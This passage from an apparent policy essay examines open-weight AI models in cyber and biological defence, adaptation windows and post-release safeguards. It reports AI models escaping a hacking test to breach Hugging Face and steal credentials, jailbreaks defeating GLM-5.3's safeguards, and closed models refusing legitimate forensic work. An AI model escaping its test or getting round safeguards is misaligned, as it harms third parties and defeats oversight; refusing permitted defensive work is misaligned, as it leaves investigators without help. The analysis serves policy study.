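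Firefox and Chrome both release updates every week. If a fix enters the public code at a random moment and reaches every user with the next weekly update, it has a 71% chance of waiting more than two days and a 93% chance of waiting more than 12 hours. With daily updates, it would never wait two days but would still have a 50% chance of waiting more than 12 hours. Ament and colleagues therefore also recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release. This would almost completely close the gap, but it would reduce the openness that lets volunteers check one another's code. Keeping fixes private may not work forever, because AI is getting better at reconstructing source code from the finished program.

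### An open model on the defending side

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to understand it.

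The company's staff first tried the leading closed models, which refused because the requests were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the records on those machines.

OpenAI disclosed that the attack came from its own closed models, which had escaped from a hacking test and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that had refused to help.

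This is the best example of open weights helping a defender, but it supports a narrower conclusion than some people draw. Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safeguards on closed models. A closed developer could approve known security teams in advance, and a good American open model would have served as well as a Chinese one. Hugging Face also had the hardware and expertise to run GLM-5.2 at short notice, which most victims of an attack lack.

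Contests between AI agents give a more general test. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on European cybersecurity law, cites 23 such contests. The defending agents patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while the attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the defenders also had to keep their services running and stop every intrusion. The paper calls this an equilibrium, which is too strong a claim because 23 contests may be too few to reveal a real advantage. The result still counts against the idea that attackers win easily whenever both sides use AI, although every defender in these contests had an AI agent running throughout.

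### Organisations that can't keep up

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about what it calls "trailing-edge" organisations. It stresses that Garfinkel and Dafoe's favourable long-run result assumes that defenders invest, and that attackers win if only they do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that under-resourced organisations with old systems, and some countries, face stronger attackers but can't adopt AI defences.

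A hospital, for example, may depend on a scanner that works only with an old version of Windows, and it can't switch off a ward's computers whenever a fix comes out. Suppose its suppliers publish 20 fixes a month and it installs each one after three months. At any time it has about 60 unpatched flaws that attackers can read about. If AI helps the suppliers find three times as many flaws, that number rises to 180 unless the hospital installs fixes faster.

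So better defence by software companies can, for a while, leave their slowest customers worse off. It is still worth looking for flaws, since attackers with the same models would find many of them anyway, but money for finding flaws should come with money for installing fixes. In July 2026 the White House announced a clearinghouse that will collect flaws found with AI, check them and pass them on to the operators of critical infrastructure. This should help with discovery, but an operator with two technicians will still have a long queue of fixes to install.

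The hospital has quicker options than replacing the scanner. It can disconnect the machine from the internet, restrict who can connect to it, and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. These steps take days or weeks, but they are somewhat inconvenient and wouldn't stop every attack.

### Using the preparation window

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner builds a general strategy on this kind of preparation. She takes a position between people who want to indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading and people who see little reason to restrict them. She accepts that AI could help terrorists kill thousands or millions of people, but thinks trying to stop the spread permanently would fail and would require increasingly invasive controls.

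Toner's reason is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. Training the best model gets more expensive each year, so governments can watch the few companies able to do it. But once a model can help a novice attack the power grid, training another with that ability gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a nuclear bomb that needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

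According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, even nuclear controls, which benefit from a physical bottleneck, have required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Toner would instead have defenders prepare during the time between a capability appearing in the best models and becoming widely available. She calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and by delaying open releases. She supports such delays if they are limited. In the meantime, infrastructure operators could train their staff and rework their security, and governments could stockpile protective equipment, monitor for disease and plan for recovery from a major attack.

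*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that efforts to limit what models can do should be combined with helping society adapt. It defines resilience as the capacity to adapt. On this view, a country with good emergency planning and well-staffed technical agencies is better prepared even for dangers that nobody has predicted.

The strategy works only if the window is long enough. Epoch AI estimates the lag in hacking at six to seven months and UK AISI at four to seven, so six months is a reasonable figure to compare with the time different defences take.

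| Defence | Time needed | Ready within six months? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a fix to browser users | About a week | Yes |
| Updating 90% of a company's Windows computers | About a week | Yes |
| Isolating an old machine | Days or weeks | Yes, if somebody does it |
| Developing and authorising a Covid vaccine (2020) | About 11 months | No |
| Replacing a hospital scanner | Often ten years or more | No |

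These times are for a single fix or product. Securing a whole country's infrastructure involves thousands of them, and many operators won't start until something goes wrong. Suppose a hospital needs three years to replace an old records system. With a six-month window, it is exposed for 30 months. If developers delayed open releases enough to double the window, it would still be exposed for 24 months. Isolating the old system would protect the hospital far more than the delay would. A delay helps most with defences that take slightly longer than the window.

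Defenders also need access to a capable model to prepare. For the Mythos generation of hacking abilities, Anthropic's selected partners had about four months with the model before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. Most other organisations had been warned but couldn't use the model.

Several windows can also overlap. If a new dangerous ability appeared every four months and each took a year to prepare for, defenders would need to run three programmes at once. Toner says that if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive together, she doesn't like our chances. Progress in 2026 has been closer to that case than to the slower one. Her strategy still seems better than the alternatives for hacking, where society can survive some failures and learn from them, but it is much less reassuring where the first failure could be a pandemic.

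### Biology

Defenders have a harder task in biology than in software because they can't update human bodies the way they update computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

Defenders may not gain much from having a better model than the attacker. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts the behaviour of proteins. Even a very capable model of this kind might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. The problem gets worse if models approach the limit of what is possible in a field, because the defenders' lead then shrinks to almost nothing, while curing a poison may still be harder than making one.

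Covid vaccines took far longer to test, manufacture and distribute than to design. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Trials and manufacturing took most of the next 11 months, and vaccinating billions of people took much longer. AI could speed up the design further without saving much time overall. This is why Toner favours measures that work against many diseases, such as broad antiviral drugs and stockpiles of masks. Governments can start on these without knowing which disease to expect.

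It is uncertain how much open models add to the danger. The best-known test dates from August 2025. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as harmful as possible, as a malicious user might. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that the retrained model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

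OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risks but went ahead. The added risk seemed small because other open models, including DeepSeek's updated R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, had scored about as well. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but it leaves out how the risk adds up over many releases.

The timing is worrying for anyone relying on a preparation window. In February 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. DeepSeek released its updated R1 three months later, in May, and vaccine factories take longer than that to build.

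A high score on such questions doesn't prove that a novice could make a weapon, since written answers can't replace laboratory practice. Zhang complains that developers rarely specify which attacker they have in mind. The same model could be useless to a lone beginner with a weekend and $1,000 but valuable to a funded team that includes a biologist. Zhang proposes describing attackers before testing begins, by their technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

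Newer evidence comes mainly from closed models. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Four months later, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 came close to Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks. If open models caught up as quickly in biology, one that might also provide such help was available by mid-2026. That model might still be harmless. As the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons, current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

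In biology, controls on physical materials are more promising than controls on models. Toner recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, and a seller can refuse a suspicious order no matter which model the customer used. Hacking has no similar checkpoint because it requires only a computer.

### Persuasion

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cites the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argues that publishing software code usually helps defenders, because flaws are hard to hide anyway and programmers fix the ones they hear about. An army, by contrast, keeps its minefields secret because outsiders have little to teach it. The case for openness is therefore strongest where defenders can act quickly on what they learn.

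Defenders can fix only some of the weaknesses that fraud and propaganda exploit. A bank that learns about cloned voices can start calling customers back on a known number within weeks, and a social network can retrain its filters. But nobody can send a correction to everyone who believed a fake recording and be sure they will accept it. People get more sceptical after seeing enough fakes, which protects them from the next one but may also make them doubt genuine recordings. That doubt would be harmful even if no single deception did much damage.

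### Misuse so far

The clearest record of harm involves image models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. These images already cause serious and lasting harm. People have also altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and have built some versions for malicious tasks. Many people download unrestricted models for harmless reasons, so the number of such models is a poor guide to the number of criminals.

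Evidence about hacking is weaker. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. It doesn't name the underlying model, and open-source agents can run on closed models. In June a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. These discussions show that hackers are interested, but not that they have carried out successful attacks.

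The low number of confirmed attacks could mean that open models aren't yet very useful to criminals. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). But investigators could also be missing attacks, since nobody but the operator has logs of what a private copy of a model does. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions and still couldn't tell which model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward.

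The small number of public cases therefore doesn't show that misuse is rare. But open models probably hadn't caused a catastrophe by late 2026, because victims would have noticed the damage even if they couldn't identify the model.

### Safeguards that survive a release

Developers can try to make open models less useful to attackers before publishing the weights. Refusals do little, because users can train them away or often get past them with prompts alone. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but Epoch AI's researchers also met no refusals in the Firefox study.

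Some protections survive because users want them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably better than other open models at resisting hijacking, in which hidden instructions on a web page or in a document take control of an agent. A company that uses GLM-5.2 has no reason to remove this protection, but it doesn't help people who are attacked by someone using the model.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection, because an attacker has to teach the model something it never learned. The leading example is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), which filtered out texts related to biological weapons using less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model. Casper and colleagues say such filtering has greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology and made that knowledge harder to restore. The *Deep Ignorance* filter also removed many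 harmless documents, which might make a model worse at ordinary biology.

Filtering has several other limits:

- It seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for narrow topics or for general habits such as refusing harmful requests.
- The details matter. OpenAI tried a version of it on gpt-oss and found it ineffective.
- A capable model may work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless texts.
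- A user can paste the missing information into a prompt or connect the model to a search engine.

Casper and colleagues write that people can undo the safeguards of any model with enough data and training. A developer can only hope to make this hard enough to deter most of them. That could still be worthwhile in biology, where good training material is harder to find and a lone attacker may not know what is missing.

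Hacking is harder to filter, since finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the person wants to fix it or exploit it. When Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement, presumably because most of it came from better programming and reasoning in general. Ament and colleagues thought that even the filtered model might be better than GLM-5.3 at attacks like the ones on Firefox.

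An attacker who still finds Kimi unhelpful can download GLM-5.3, which Z.ai deliberately gave practice at finding vulnerabilities.
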